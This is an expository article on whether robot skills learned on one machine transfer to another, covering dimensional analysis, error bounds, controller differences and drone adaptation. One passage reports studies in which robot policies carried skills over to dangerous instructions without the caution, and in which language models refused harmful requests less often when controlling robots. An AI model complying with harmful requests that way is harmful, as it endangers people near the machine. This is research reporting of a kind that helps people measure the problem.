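# When robot skills fail to transfer to a different machine, and what that implies about how general AI is

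## What it means for a skill to transfer to another machine

Cross-embodiment transfer means that a learning system acquires a skill on one machine and uses it on a different one. Engineers want it because gathering robot experience takes a lot of time and equipment. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, give the example of RT-1, a robot control model whose roughly 130,000 demonstrations took 13 robots 17 months to collect. If a skill learned on one robot also works on the next, engineers don't have to repeat that collection. If it only seems to work, the second machine may drop things, hit things or hurt someone, and it may be much heavier than the machine in the test.

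The company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.7 on data from many kinds of robot. Most of its laundry-folding data came from fixed stations with two light arms. In April 2026, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could also fold a T-shirt with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, although the company had collected no folding data on them. The UR5e arms are much heavier and considerably longer, stand at the two sides of the table instead of along one edge, and have differently shaped grippers. The model folded shirts with them about as well as expert human operators attempting the task on that robot for the first time. In this example, the light station is the source robot, the machine on which the system learned the skill, and the UR5e pair is the target robot, the different machine that has to use it.

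The skill that moved from one machine to the other is a policy, the learned rule that turns what a system observes into its next action. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid h_t, c)$, a probability distribution over the next $H$ actions, given the history $h_t$ of observations and earlier actions and a context $c$. The context can hold an instruction, a picture of the goal or a description of the robot's own body, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. π0.7 is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Its builders took a network pretrained on images and text and trained it further to turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands, fifty steps at a time.

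Embodiment means the body through which a system acts: its shape, mass, sensors, motors and low-level controller. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (Ai, Christensen and Su, 2026) also counts the controller as part of the embodiment. Two robots of the same design differ in manufacturing tolerances, calibration and payload. A single robot also changes as its motors wear and its sensors drift, so after a year of use and a repair it can count as another machine.

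Dynamics is how a machine's state changes in response to commands, given its mass, friction, motor limits and delays. On every robot, π0.7 sends its commands to a PD controller, which pushes each joint towards its commanded position in proportion to the remaining error and brakes it in proportion to how fast that error is shrinking. An arm with more inertia accelerates less under the same push and takes more effort to stop. Timing also differs, because the heavy UR5e arms run at 20 commands a second and the other robots at 50. The same fifty steps therefore last two and a half seconds on the UR5e and one second on the others.

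The action interface is the form in which a policy gives commands, such as joint angles, gripper positions or, for a vehicle, waypoints. It sounds like a formatting detail, but joint angles mean nothing apart from the arm they belong to. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization for Embodied Manipulation*, express the position and orientation of robot $b$'s tool as

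$$T_b(q) = T_b^{\text{root}} \, F_b(q) \, T_b^{\text{tool}}$$

where $q$ is the list of joint angles. The first factor describes where the arm stands, the middle one what its chain of links does with the angles, and the last how the tool sits on the wrist. All three depend on the robot. Send the same $q$ to another arm, even one with the same number of joints, and its tool may end up somewhere else. Padding shorter lists with blanks makes them fit the network and does nothing for their meaning.

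A policy can instead command the pose of the gripper (the "end-effector") and leave the joint angles to a solver. This specifies where the gripper should go, but the second arm may be unable to reach that pose, or its elbow may hit something on the way. π0.7 can use either kind of command, and it used joint commands in the folding test.

### What "it transfers" can claim

He and Xu describe a transfer problem by its sources, its target and a budget, which covers the demonstrations, robot time, computing or human effort available for the target. Zero-shot transfer sets that budget to zero, so the target robot starts work with no training data of its own for the task. The term can mean that the robot is new, that the task is new, or that only their combination is new, so readers need to know which applies before judging a result.

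The weakest claim of transfer is that a skill works on a robot already in the training data, on a task the data covers. *FoldNet++* (2026), which presents a synthetic dataset for T-shirt folding, tests its model on a real Galbot, a robot type included in the training data. This tests transfer from simulation to hardware, but not to a new body. Such results are useful because one policy for many robots is easier to maintain than many policies. But He and Xu observe that the headline results from pooling robot data come from robots in the pool, and that only a test on a held-out robot provides evidence about transfer to new bodies.

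The shirt case involves a stronger claim, that a known robot can do a task for which it has no data. π0.7's training set included the UR5e pair doing other jobs, such as putting a pouch into a backpack. Li and colleagues make this claim exact with a graph that has robots on one side, tasks on the other and a line for every robot-task pair that has demonstrations. They test only on missing lines, but every robot and every task in the test has a line somewhere. The appeal of this kind of transfer is mostly economic, because twenty robots and fifty tasks make a thousand pairs, and collecting demonstrations for all of them would be expensive.

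Ai, Christensen and Su explain that such a test is easier than one on a wholly new robot because data from other tasks may already show how the machine senses, moves and responds to commands. The test can still have hidden difficulties. *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) covers transfer from an arm called Piper to a related arm, Piper-X, on five tasks for which Piper-X has no data. The two arms have identical sensors and report the same number of joint readings, so the size of the input does not indicate which arm the policy is controlling.

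A robot is wholly unseen if the policy has no data from it for any task. In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation on a huge number of computer-generated arms, then tested it on a real OpenYAM arm with a fine-tipped gripper. Neither the arm nor the gripper was in its training data, but one of the rival policies in the same comparison had trained on that type of arm. A robot is therefore unseen only relative to a particular training set. A policy can still be given information about an unseen robot's body. OmniAct, for example, receives a map of the robot's joints, with their positions, axes and connections.

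Many claims of transfer to a new machine are only partly about a new body. According to *Cloak* (2026), the RDT2 policy transfers across robot arms, but always with the parallel-jaw gripper it trained on. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that "zero-shot" for V-JEPA 2-AC, a predictive model for robot control, refers to new scenes with a type of robot that was in its training data. Even developers may not know exactly what was new. Ai, Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was so large and varied that they found it hard to establish which tasks were truly unseen.

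Ai, Christensen and Su conclude that readers can infer little about difficulty from the word "unseen" alone. They want studies to report how the target robot differs from the training robots, which control interface the policy used, what it assumed about the task, and what information it had about the target's body at test time.

Few-shot adaptation, unlike zero-shot transfer, allows a small amount of data from the target robot. Researchers differ on how much counts as small. He and Xu cite systems that adapt to new tasks and arms from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, while *FoldNet++* used 5,000 episodes to fine-tune its model for ARX, a robot left out of the first stage of training. A claim of quick adaptation should state the amount of data used and compare the result with a policy trained on the target data alone. Adding data from other robots can make the policy perform worse than one trained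 only on target data, which is called negative transfer.

### The same movement, or another way to the goal

Two robots that succeed at the same task may share a way of doing it or only the goal. Ai, Christensen and Su call it motion-level transfer when the tool's movement, or its pattern of contact with the object, stays the same but different joints produce it. In strategy-level transfer, the goal stays the same but the way of reaching it changes. In their example, one robot can shake a crumpled garment open, while another, whose dynamics may not allow the shake, does better to unfold it slowly, one part at a time.

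The training method of Li and colleagues transfers motions between robots. It converts a demonstrated grasp of a cup into a target for the tool's position, orientation and opening, and the other robots learn their own joint angles for that target. Before using a target, the method checks that a solver can find a way for the arm to reach it. If it can't, that arm gets no guidance from the demonstration, and the method does not specify what the arm should do instead.

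The shirt case goes somewhat further. Human operators of the light arms often approached the cloth with a tilted gripper, which held the fabric against the table before the lift. On the UR5e pair, the model grasped the cloth vertically, which suited the position of those longer arms better than copying the source robot's grasp would have. The change of strategy is modest, since the shirt goes through the same folds.

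The distinction limits what a successful test can show. If a robot repeats a familiar gripper path with different joints, its success doesn't show what would happen if the path were out of reach or too fast for its motors. The action interface can even rule out the better strategy in advance. Ai, Christensen and Su warn that using gripper commands means assuming that the gripper's motion is enough to complete the task, but some tasks need whole-body coordination or a particular dynamic response.

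### Task knowledge, control and safety

Fan and colleagues divide the problem into two parts, carrying knowledge of the task from one robot to another and fitting behaviour to each robot's physical capabilities. In the folding case, knowledge of the task covers which edge of the shirt goes where and what a finished fold looks like. Control covers how to move the grippers into place with these particular arms and motors. A model can have either without the other. π0.7 could learn a good deal about driving the UR5e arms from data on other jobs, but nothing about shirts. Conversely, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that recognizing a cup does not establish how to grip it, and that a motion feasible for one arm may be impossible for another.

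Safety needs separate treatment. A safety property is a behaviour that people rely on to prevent harm, such as refusing a dangerous instruction, noticing a hazard or keeping within force limits. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts robot safety into four types. Physical safety concerns harm to people, objects and the robot itself. Procedural safety means keeping steps in order and the situation recoverable. Operational safety means not continuing to act autonomously once that has become unsafe. Semantic safety concerns hazardous or misunderstood instructions. These types depend on the robot's body to very different degrees. An instruction to put poison in a drink is dangerous whichever robot receives it, whereas stopping distance depends on the machine's mass and brakes.

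Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) build on this difference in *CrossSafe*. They hypothesize that robots can largely share the reasoning about a hazard, which includes detecting an obstacle, recognizing that the robot should avoid it, and choosing a safe action in the abstract. How to carry out that action depends on the robot's body. Two arms whose grippers follow the same path can swing their elbows through different parts of the room, so the same command may be safe on one arm and cause a collision on the other. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), robots share a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions. Each robot also has a separate module for its stopping distance, footprint, joint limits and steepest passable slope, which the learned model cannot override.

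The other half, recognizing hazards, may not transfer with the rest of the model. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs safe instructions with dangerous ones that require similar movements. It reports that, on a single robot, a policy fine-tuned only on the safe instructions carried its skill over to the dangerous ones, but not the caution to go with it. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) kept each language model fixed and changed only its interface, from text to robot control. The models then refused harmful requests much less often.

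### The question about general AI, and an order for judging

General-purpose models now control robots too. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra operating arms, humanoids and mobile platforms, with success that depends heavily on the task. How much can we infer from the label "general-purpose" about how a model will perform on a machine or in a high-stakes use that nobody has tested, and does safe behaviour transfer as far as competence does?

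Someone judging such a promise for a particular machine can start by working out how its hardware differs from the original machine's in mass, reach, sensors, timing and action interface. The next step is to look at the record for that type of machine, since drones, legged robots and arms fail in different ways. The third is to check which of the claims above the tests support. Moving a driving system from cars to heavy trucks calls for all three steps, because the vehicle changes and the system's operational design domain (the road types, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for) may change too.

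By that point, the harm a failure does matters as much as how often failures happen, and a machine that can do more harm requires stronger evidence before anyone relies on it. We also need separate evidence on whether safe behaviour survives the move into a robot. We need that evidence before we can reasonably ask what robots reveal about general-purpose models, and how far the answer applies to high-stakes uses that involve no robot.

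## Working out how much the new machine differs

Two machines with very different specifications can still suit the same policy. An arm with twice the mass may behave much like the original if its motors are correspondingly stronger, but with the original motors it may be unable to do the job at all. A list of differences is therefore most useful when it compares quantities that work against each other, such as the torque (turning force) a motor can produce and the torque gravity exerts on what the motor lifts. Dimensional analysis is a systematic way to find these comparisons. Engineers have long used it to relate tests on small models to full-size ships and aircraft.

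### Exact transfer between two pendulums

The central result is the Buckingham π theorem, which Edgar Buckingham published in 1914. Physical laws don't depend on whether we measure in metres or feet, so an equation linking $n$ physical quantities, whose units come from $d$ basic dimensions such as mass, length and time, is usually equivalent to one linking only $n-d$ unitless ratios.

*Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem* (Girard, 2023) applies dimensional analysis to robot control. A policy trained for one machine has that machine's mass, length and motor limit built into it, but a neural network or a lookup table has no separate parameters for changing them. Girard calls these quantities the context, and includes the settings of the task, such as how heavily the policy's designer penalized effort. If every unitless ratio in the context is the same for two machines,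 rescaling the inputs and outputs of the best policy for one gives the best policy for the other. The proof treats the policy as a black box, so it covers neural networks too.

Girard's main example is a pendulum with a motor at its pivot, which has to swing a weight from hanging to upright. Its motion follows

$$ml^2\ddot{\theta} - mgl\sin\theta = \tau$$

where $m$ is the mass, $l$ the length, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $\theta$ the angle from upright and $\tau$ the motor's torque, which cannot exceed $\tau_{\max}$. The best policy is the one that minimizes the integral of $q^2\theta^2 + \tau^2$ over time, so $q$ sets how much an error in angle counts against effort. The product $mgl$ is the most torque gravity can exert, which happens when the pendulum is horizontal. Two ratios have to match for exact transfer, $\tau_{\max}/mgl$ and $q/mgl$.

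With a mass of 1 kg, a length of 1 m and a 5 Nm motor, $mgl$ is 9.81 Nm and the torque ratio is about 0.51. Doubling both the mass and the length makes $mgl$ four times as large, or 39.2 Nm, so the larger pendulum needs a motor of about 20 Nm to restore the ratio. Its natural swing is also slower, by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. If $f_1$ is the small pendulum's policy, the large pendulum's policy is

$$f_2(\theta, \dot{\theta}) = 4\, f_1(\theta, \sqrt{2}\,\dot{\theta})$$

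The controller multiplies the measured speed by about 1.41, looks up the torque the small pendulum would use at that speed, and applies four times that torque. The weight $q$ must also be four times as large, or the two policies would be solutions to different problems. Girard checked the theorem by computing the best policies separately for a standard pendulum, one of double length and one of double mass, under three sets of ratios. Within each set, the rescaled policies agreed apart from small errors caused by the computational grid.

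If the larger pendulum keeps the 5 Nm motor, its torque ratio falls to about 0.13. Rescaling no longer helps, because the policy will command up to 20 Nm and the motor can supply only 5. With no friction and a motor that always pushes as hard as it can, reversing each time the pendulum comes to rest, the weight goes over the top on the second push at a ratio of 0.51 and on the eighth at 0.13. A policy computed for the stronger motor would start its final push from positions where the weaker one can't finish. Girard found that, with $q/mgl$ at 0.5, the best policy is almost always at full torque in one direction or the other when the torque ratio is below about 0.3, and that the motor's limit hardly affects the policy when the ratio is above about 2.5.

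So the ratios don't all have to match exactly. Once a motor has torque to spare, adding more changes little. Someone comparing two machines should therefore check whether the new ratio is higher or lower than the original.

Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, tested the idea on a real pendulum. They trained a neural network policy in simulation for a mass of 1.07 kg, a length of 0.37 m and a torque limit of 1.6 Nm. Then they varied the mass, length and torque limit of the real pendulum and compared the rescaled policy with the unchanged one. They chose two of the altered pendulums to have nearly the same torque ratio as the original, about 0.41, and the rescaled policy worked as well on those two as on the original. On the others, it was no longer guaranteed to be optimal but still generally did better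 than the unchanged policy. Extra torque didn't harm the performance of either policy.

They also tried HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, varying its total mass, leg length and body length from half to double the original. The rescaling used leg length as its unit and did not correct for body length, so a runner with unusual proportions still differed from what the policy had been trained on. Longer bodies caused less trouble than shorter ones, which flip over more easily.

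### Writing the list as ratios

The runner has more parts than the pendulum, and Pascoa and colleagues' ratios for it cover much of what an engineer would want to compare on a robot arm or a walking machine. The table adds the items that don't arise with a simulated runner.

| Difference | What to compare on the two machines |
|---|---|
| Mass and motor limits | Maximum torque against gravity's torque, $\tau_{\max}/mgl$ |
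| Inertia inside the motors | Motor inertia against the inertia of the load, $I_m/ml^2$ |
| Stiffness and damping of the joints | $k/mgl$ and $b/(m\sqrt{gl^3})$ |
| Delay and time between commands | Delay against the machine's own time scale, $t\sqrt{g/l}$ |
| Reach | Each link's length against a reference length, and the distances in the task against the reach |
| Contact surfaces | Friction coefficients, which have no units to begin with |
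| Sensing | Camera positions, fields of view, noise, and which quantities the machine measures at all |
| Low-level controller | The type of command it accepts, and its gains (how hard it corrects an error) |

Size alone changes several of these ratios. A machine built from the same materials at twice the size in every direction has eight times the mass, and since its arms are also twice as long, gravity's torque on them is sixteen times as large. Motor torque would have to grow by the same factor to keep their ratio the same. A control loop that is fast enough for a large machine can be too slow for a small one, because the same delay is a larger fraction of the small machine's time scale. For a pendulum 1 m long, the time scale $\sqrt{l/g}$ is about a third of a second, so a delay of 50 milliseconds is about a sixth of it. For a 10 cm pendulum, the same delay is about half the time scale.

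Some quantities in the task don't scale with the robot. A gripper twice the size still has to pick up the same cup, so even a perfectly scaled robot has a different ratio of finger size to handle size. Friction can also prevent a policy from transferring. In Girard's second example, cars of different lengths on a slippery road can share a braking policy if their centre of gravity is at the same fraction of the wheelbase. These cars all have the same curve relating grip to wheel slip. Different tyres or a different road would change that curve, and no rescaling of the policy would correct for it. Contact is also hard to measure in advance. He and Xu note that it depends on fine surface texture, which the standard files that describe robots to simulators leave out.

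All of this assumes that the machine's physical parameters are known. Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025), in *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*, trained policies directly on unitless quantities, using simulated pendulums and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained on a single machine stayed robust when the mass and length changed, but the method needs the current values to convert its inputs. Those values may be unknown for a worn or loaded robot, which is one reason some policies for legged robots and drones infer the dynamics while running. Small mismatches between machines also matter. Pascoa and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to move a controller from a small model vehicle to a simulated full-size one. The transfer mostly worked but needed more tuning, which they attribute to a few parameters that the model vehicle couldn't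 match.

### Putting a limit on the loss

When the ratios are only roughly equal, Girard's theorem gives no guarantee. The simulation lemma instead limits how much an error in the dynamics can change a policy's expected return. The lemma dates back to Kearns and Singh (2002), and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives both the original and a sharper version.

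Suppose that the same policy runs on two machines and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. A discount $\gamma$ makes each step count slightly less than the one before it, and the value $V$ is the expected discounted total. The two machines give the same rewards but respond slightly differently to commands. To measure that difference, list every possible next state, take the gap between its probabilities on the two machines, and add up the gaps. This sum is the L1 error. If it is never more than $\epsilon$, the lemma is

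$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount of 0.99, the highest possible value is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. An L1 error of 0.01 means that half a percent of the probability has moved from some outcomes to others, so at most one step in 200 goes differently. The bound is then $0.99 \times 0.01 / (2 \times 0.01^2) = 49.5$, so a difference that would be hard to notice in any single step could lower the policy's value by about half the maximum.

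The large number comes from the square of $1-\gamma$. With this discount, the effective horizon is about 100 steps, so there are about 100 chances for something to go wrong, and each can spoil about 100 steps of later reward. An error in the rewards affects only the step where it occurs, so it is much less severe, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. In this example, a reward error of 0.01 per step would reduce the total by at most 1 point out of 100.

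The lemma overstates the danger because its usual proof lets new probability go astray at every step, even after all of it has already done so. With an L1 error of 0.05 the bound reaches 247.5, on a scale that stops at 100. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two machines still have in common, which shrinks by at most a factor of $1-\epsilon/2$ per step. With identical rewards, their bound is

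$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)}$$

which comes to about 33.1 in the example. No general bound can be lower, because they also describe a case that reaches it. One machine stays forever in a state that earns 1 per step, while the other has a half-percent chance at each step of dropping into a state that earns nothing, from which it never returns. For a robot, that could be a fall or a broken part. The loss can double if the policy was the best one for the wrong machine, since it may have passed over a policy that would have done better on the right one.

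That case also shows why the bound is a poor forecast. If the second machine could recover from its mishap in one step, the same L1 error would barely reduce its performance. The lemma has to cover the worst machine consistent with the error, and the largest error in any state, including states the robot never visits. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains have to come from how engineers train their models of a machine, because sharper analysis can add little.

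A more basic problem for robots is that the lemma's measure of error ignores how far apart two states are. Suppose two arms move without any randomness, and one always stops a millimetre short of the other. Their next states never coincide, so the L1 error is 2, the highest possible, and even the sharper bound comes to 99 out of 100. Both figures would be the same if the gap were half a metre. The lemma does establish that small errors per step can add up to a large loss over a long task, but someone has to run the machine to find out whether they do. Success in short trials on a new machine is therefore weak evidence of success in long ones.

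### When errors change what the robot sees next

The simulation lemma concerns how a machine moves. A policy may also fail because the new machine's cameras show it something unfamiliar, and for that researchers often borrow a result about classifiers. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how well a rule $h$ that sorts examples from one source into two classes will do on examples from another. Leaving out a term for the limited number of samples, their answer is

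$$\text{err}_{\text{new}}(h) \le \text{err}_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda$$

The divergence $d$ measures how different the two sets of examples are. It is based on how much the rate at which two rules disagree can change from one set to the other. An engineer can estimate it without correct answers from the new source by training a classifier to tell old examples from new ones. The harder they are to tell apart, the smaller the divergence. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single rule can achieve on the two sources. For example, when a company moves a spam filter to a new user, $\lambda$ is small if the old and new users mostly agree about what counts as spam. If they don't, no single rule can satisfy both, even if their email looks similar.

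This bound is useful for comparing robots because it separates two problems that a drop in performance doesn't distinguish. Moving a camera changes the policy's input images, and may be fairly easy to correct for. Changing the controller can leave every image the same but change the correct command for each one, so that $d$ is close to zero and $\lambda$ is large. More varied training images won't help then, because the policy needs information about which machine it is controlling. Unfortunately, $\lambda$ is also the term that nobody can estimate without correct answers from the new machine, which for a robot means demonstrations.

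The bound gives no guarantee for a robot, though, because it assumes yes-or-no answers and independent examples. He and Xu accept it only as a vocabulary for diagnosing failures. A spam filter's mistake on one message doesn't affect which message comes next. But if a robot misses the handle of a cup and pushes the cup sideways, its next image shows a cup where none of the demonstrations had one. Recordings made before the policy took control don't contain that image, so neither the old error rate nor the divergence reflects it.

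*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a policy's errors can compound even on a machine where disturbances die out by themselves. On some such machines, any policy that learns only from an expert's demonstrations, and whose actions vary smoothly with the state and involve no randomness, will make errors in use that exceed its errors on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. With discrete actions, such as words in a text, that factor grows at most with the square of the length, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

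The idea behind the proof bears directly on new machines. It involves two machines with different dynamics, each with its own expert, and demonstrations that don't reveal which machine they came from. Each expert's corrections stabilize that expert's machine but would destabilize the other. A policy that does nothing would be safe on both but wouldn't imitate either expert, and a policy that does imitate will destabilize one of the machines. Simchowitz and colleagues were analysing use on the machine that produced the demonstrations. The dynamics are just as uncertain for a policy on a different robot, and its initial errors are probably larger.

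In simulations of a deliberately hard case, errors grew less when the policy chose its actions partly at random, with the randomness depending on the state, and less still when it carried out four or eight actions in a row before looking at the result. Demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out around the expert's usual path also help. If the machine is naturally unstable, like a pendulum balanced upright, no method that learns only from an expert's demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in every case without this spread.

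### The same arm under different controllers

The low-level controller is easy to leave off the list because no camera shows it. In *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (October 2026), Yang, Finn and Sadigh kept the robot the same, a small WidowX arm, and changed only its controller. They used six types of controller, with four settings of the gains for each. Some controllers accepted joint positions or speeds and others a position for the gripper, and some held their position stiffly while others yielded when pushed. For every combination of controller and setting, the dataset has 30 demonstrations of each of four tasks (wiping a whiteboard, plugging in a USB connector, opening a tap and throwing a block), or 2,880 in total. They reserved a fifth task, inserting a tool bit, for testing.

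Translating the commands for the new controller didn't work in the experiment. Engineers who know how both controllers turn position error into torque can calculate the command that makes the new one produce the same torque as the old one. This probably failed because the torques stop matching when something moves the joint. For example, a soft controller that applies 10 Nm per radian of error produces 1 Nm when its target is 0.1 radians ahead of the joint. A stiff controller that applies 40 Nm per radian produces the same torque with a target 0.025 radians ahead. If the gripper then meets an obstacle that pushes the joint back by 0.05 radians, the soft controller produces 1.5 Nm and the stiff one produces 3 Nm. The policy can't correct this immediately, because it issues commands 10 to 50 times a second, while the controller adjusts the torque 500 to 1,000 times a second.

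People who operate these controllers adapt to their stiffness. With a soft controller, a demonstrator presses the USB connector against the port and feels around for the opening. With a stiff one, the same movement jams the connector, so the demonstrator lines it up first and avoids touching the port early. In whiteboard wiping with soft settings, pressing into the board succeeded 80–90% of the time, while cautiously tracing the surface succeeded 15–25% of the time. With stiff settings, tracing succeeded 75–85% of the time, and pressing produced too much force.

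To find out what information a policy needs, Yang and colleagues tested it on combinations of task and controller that did not appear in its demonstrations, although each task and each controller had appeared separately. They ran 20 trials for each combination.

| What the policy had to go on | Success with no demonstrations of the pairing | Success with five |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's type and settings | 12% | 34% |
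| A measured model of how the arm responds to commands | 27% | 47% |
| Three recordings of another task under the same controller | 50% | 69% |
| Recordings of the same task under the same controller (upper limit) | 75% | – |

A correct description of the controller thus helped little by itself, and an accurate model of the dynamics closed less than a quarter of the gap to the upper limit. The recordings of another task helped more because they also showed how a skilled person uses that controller.

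In a second test, the controller type was absent from the training data. A policy trained on the pooled data succeeded 17.5% of the time. Adding translated commands to the training data lowered this to 15%, because the same controller label now came with conflicting ways of doing the task. With recordings as context, the policy succeeded 50.3% of the time. The comparison slightly favours this method, because it received three recordings that a skilled operator had to make with the new controller. The study also used only one arm, one laboratory and one underlying model. Still, the arm and cameras were identical throughout, which rules out an unfamiliar body or view as the cause of the failures.

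Results from large multi-robot datasets may hide this weakness. Yang and colleagues point out that each robot in these datasets usually sits in its own laboratory with one fixed controller, so a policy can identify its controller from the background of the picture. Ai and colleagues expect that shortcut to become less reliable as collections grow, because robots that look alike can respond differently to the same command. Anyone judging a new installation should therefore ask for the controller's type and gains as well as the arm's model number, and for recordings of the arm at work. Recordings that focused on moments of contact raised success to 50%, while recordings of the arm moving freely through the air left it at 30%, however long they were.

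## Carrying flight and walking skills to machines of other weights and shapes

A policy doesn't need recordings from a new machine if it can infer how that machine responds while controlling it. This has worked best on drones and walking robots. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained one small network that flew ten real quadrotors (drones with four rotors) without training data from any of them. The heaviest weighed about 75 times as much as the lightest.

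### Caution or inference

Engineers train almost all of these policies in simulation, where they can easily change a machine's mass or motors. One option is domain randomization, in which the simulator randomly picks a mass, motor strength, friction and delays for the machine at the start of each practice run. The policy controls that machine for a few seconds, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy according to the reward it earned. After millions of steps, the policy can control machines across much of the range. But its only input is the machine's current state, such as its position and speed, which doesn't identify the machine, so the policy needs a single response to each state that works for every machine.

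A policy that can't tell which drone it is flying has to be cautious. RAPTOR's simulated drones, for example, have motors that can lift between 1.5 and 5 times the drone's weight. When descending at 3 metres a second, the weakest drone needs about 90 cm to stop at full thrust, and the strongest needs about 11 cm. The policy therefore has to start braking at least 90 cm above the ground with both. Hovering is also a problem, because it takes two-thirds of full thrust on the weakest drone, and the same command would shoot the strongest one upwards.

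The other option is to give the policy a memory of its recent commands and how the machine responded to each. In an example from Eschmann and colleagues, every command takes effect one step late, and doubling the command quadruples the acceleration. From this, the policy can infer the motor's delay and the shape of its thrust curve. As with the pendulums, it needs only the ratio of thrust to mass, not the two values separately.

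Both ideas come from attempts to move policies from simulation to real hardware, which He and Xu trace back to 2017. That year, Tobin and colleagues randomized textures, lighting and camera positions in synthetic images, and a detector trained only on those images could locate real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2018, Peng and colleagues extended randomization to mass, friction and delay. The same year, Tan and colleagues found that for a four-legged robot they also had to improve the simulator's model of its motors. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues used rapid motor adaptation on the Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot. The policy first trains in simulation with access to the true physical parameters, which an encoder compresses into a short list of numbers. A second network then learns to predict that list from recent commands and sensor readings. On the real robot, where nobody knows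 the true values, the policy uses the prediction.

In *Learning a Single Near-hover Position Controller for Vastly Different Quadcopters*, Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues (2022) applied rapid motor adaptation to drones and compared it with a cautious policy. Their encoder compressed 18 physical parameters into six numbers, which a second network predicted from the last 0.8 seconds of flight. In simulation, each policy had to stabilize 100 drones from a random position and tilt, with parameters from a slightly wider range than in training. The cautious policy succeeded 18% of the time and the adaptive one 66%. A policy given the true parameters succeeded 69% of the time, so inferring the drone's properties from flight gave nearly all the benefit of knowing them. Predicting the physical parameters themselves led to only 38% success, probably because that is a harder problem than flying requires.

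The same adaptive policy flew two real drones, weighing 177 g and 792 g. When the researchers added weight to the larger one in flight, it sank before recovering and took about two seconds to adapt.

### RAPTOR's thousand teachers

Eschmann and colleagues first tried to train a single policy with memory by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The training showed no sign of converging, so they divided the work into three steps.

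The researchers first generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors weighing between 20 g and 5 kg. They sampled sizes evenly and derived each mass from the cube of the size, because sampling masses evenly would have produced mostly large drones. They based arm length, thrust and inertia on the mass, with some variation, so the designs resembled drones someone might build.

Next, they trained a separate teacher policy for each drone by reinforcement learning. Each teacher flies only one drone, so it doesn't need to fly cautiously. It also receives quantities that most real drones don't measure, such as motor speeds.

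Finally, they distilled the teachers into one student by training it to copy them. The student flies each drone without information about which drone it is, and at every moment that drone's teacher supplies the command it would have given. Two drones in the same position may need different commands, so the student can match both teachers only by using its memory to tell the drones apart. After a short warm-up, the student does all the flying itself, so it practises recovering from its own mistakes and its errors compound less.

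The student is a recurrent network that carries a memory of 16 numbers from one step to the next. It has 2,084 parameters and uses less than a tenth of the computing power of even the smallest drones' flight controllers. Training took about 36 hours on a laptop. To check whether the student infers the dynamics, Eschmann and colleagues fitted a linear formula that estimates a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the 16 numbers. The formula accounted for about 95% of the variation between drones, although the network was not trained to estimate that ratio.

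They then flew the policy on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg, with different motors, propellers and flight-control software. On a figure-eight lasting 10 seconds, the typical distance from the intended path was between 7 and 19 cm, depending on the drone. When the figure-eight took 5.5 seconds, the distance was between 17 and 29 cm.

Eschmann and colleagues also tested whether adaptability makes a policy less agile. On the faster loop, a policy trained only for the Crazyflie, a 35 g drone, had an error of 17 cm, and RAPTOR had 19 cm on the same drone. Counting only horizontal error, the figures were 15 and 19 cm. The difference is small, given that RAPTOR also flies nine other drones. When they pushed some of the smallest drones harder, the policy kept them stable but overshot so much that the figure-eight was barely recognizable. They suspect this is mainly because the policy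 sees only the current target point and not the path ahead, a limit that would have little to do with adaptability. *MAVEN* (2026) gives some support to this view. Its adaptive policy flew a fast course three times without landing, while attached magnets raised the drone's mass by up to 66.7%.

The tests on larger drones are weaker evidence about agility, because Eschmann and colleagues didn't push these drones to their limits for fear of crashes. In the heaviest test, the policy could hover a drone carrying 1.2 kg of water. With half that load, it could also follow a path.

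### Surprises outside the training range

Some departures from the training conditions did little harm. The policy trained only on simulated drones with rigid frames and four identical propellers, but it also flew a drone with a flexible frame and another with a mixture of two- and three-blade propellers. In a separate simulator, it kept a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12 stable, though with substantial height error. That ratio was more than double the training maximum, and tracking became excellent once the researchers capped it at 5.

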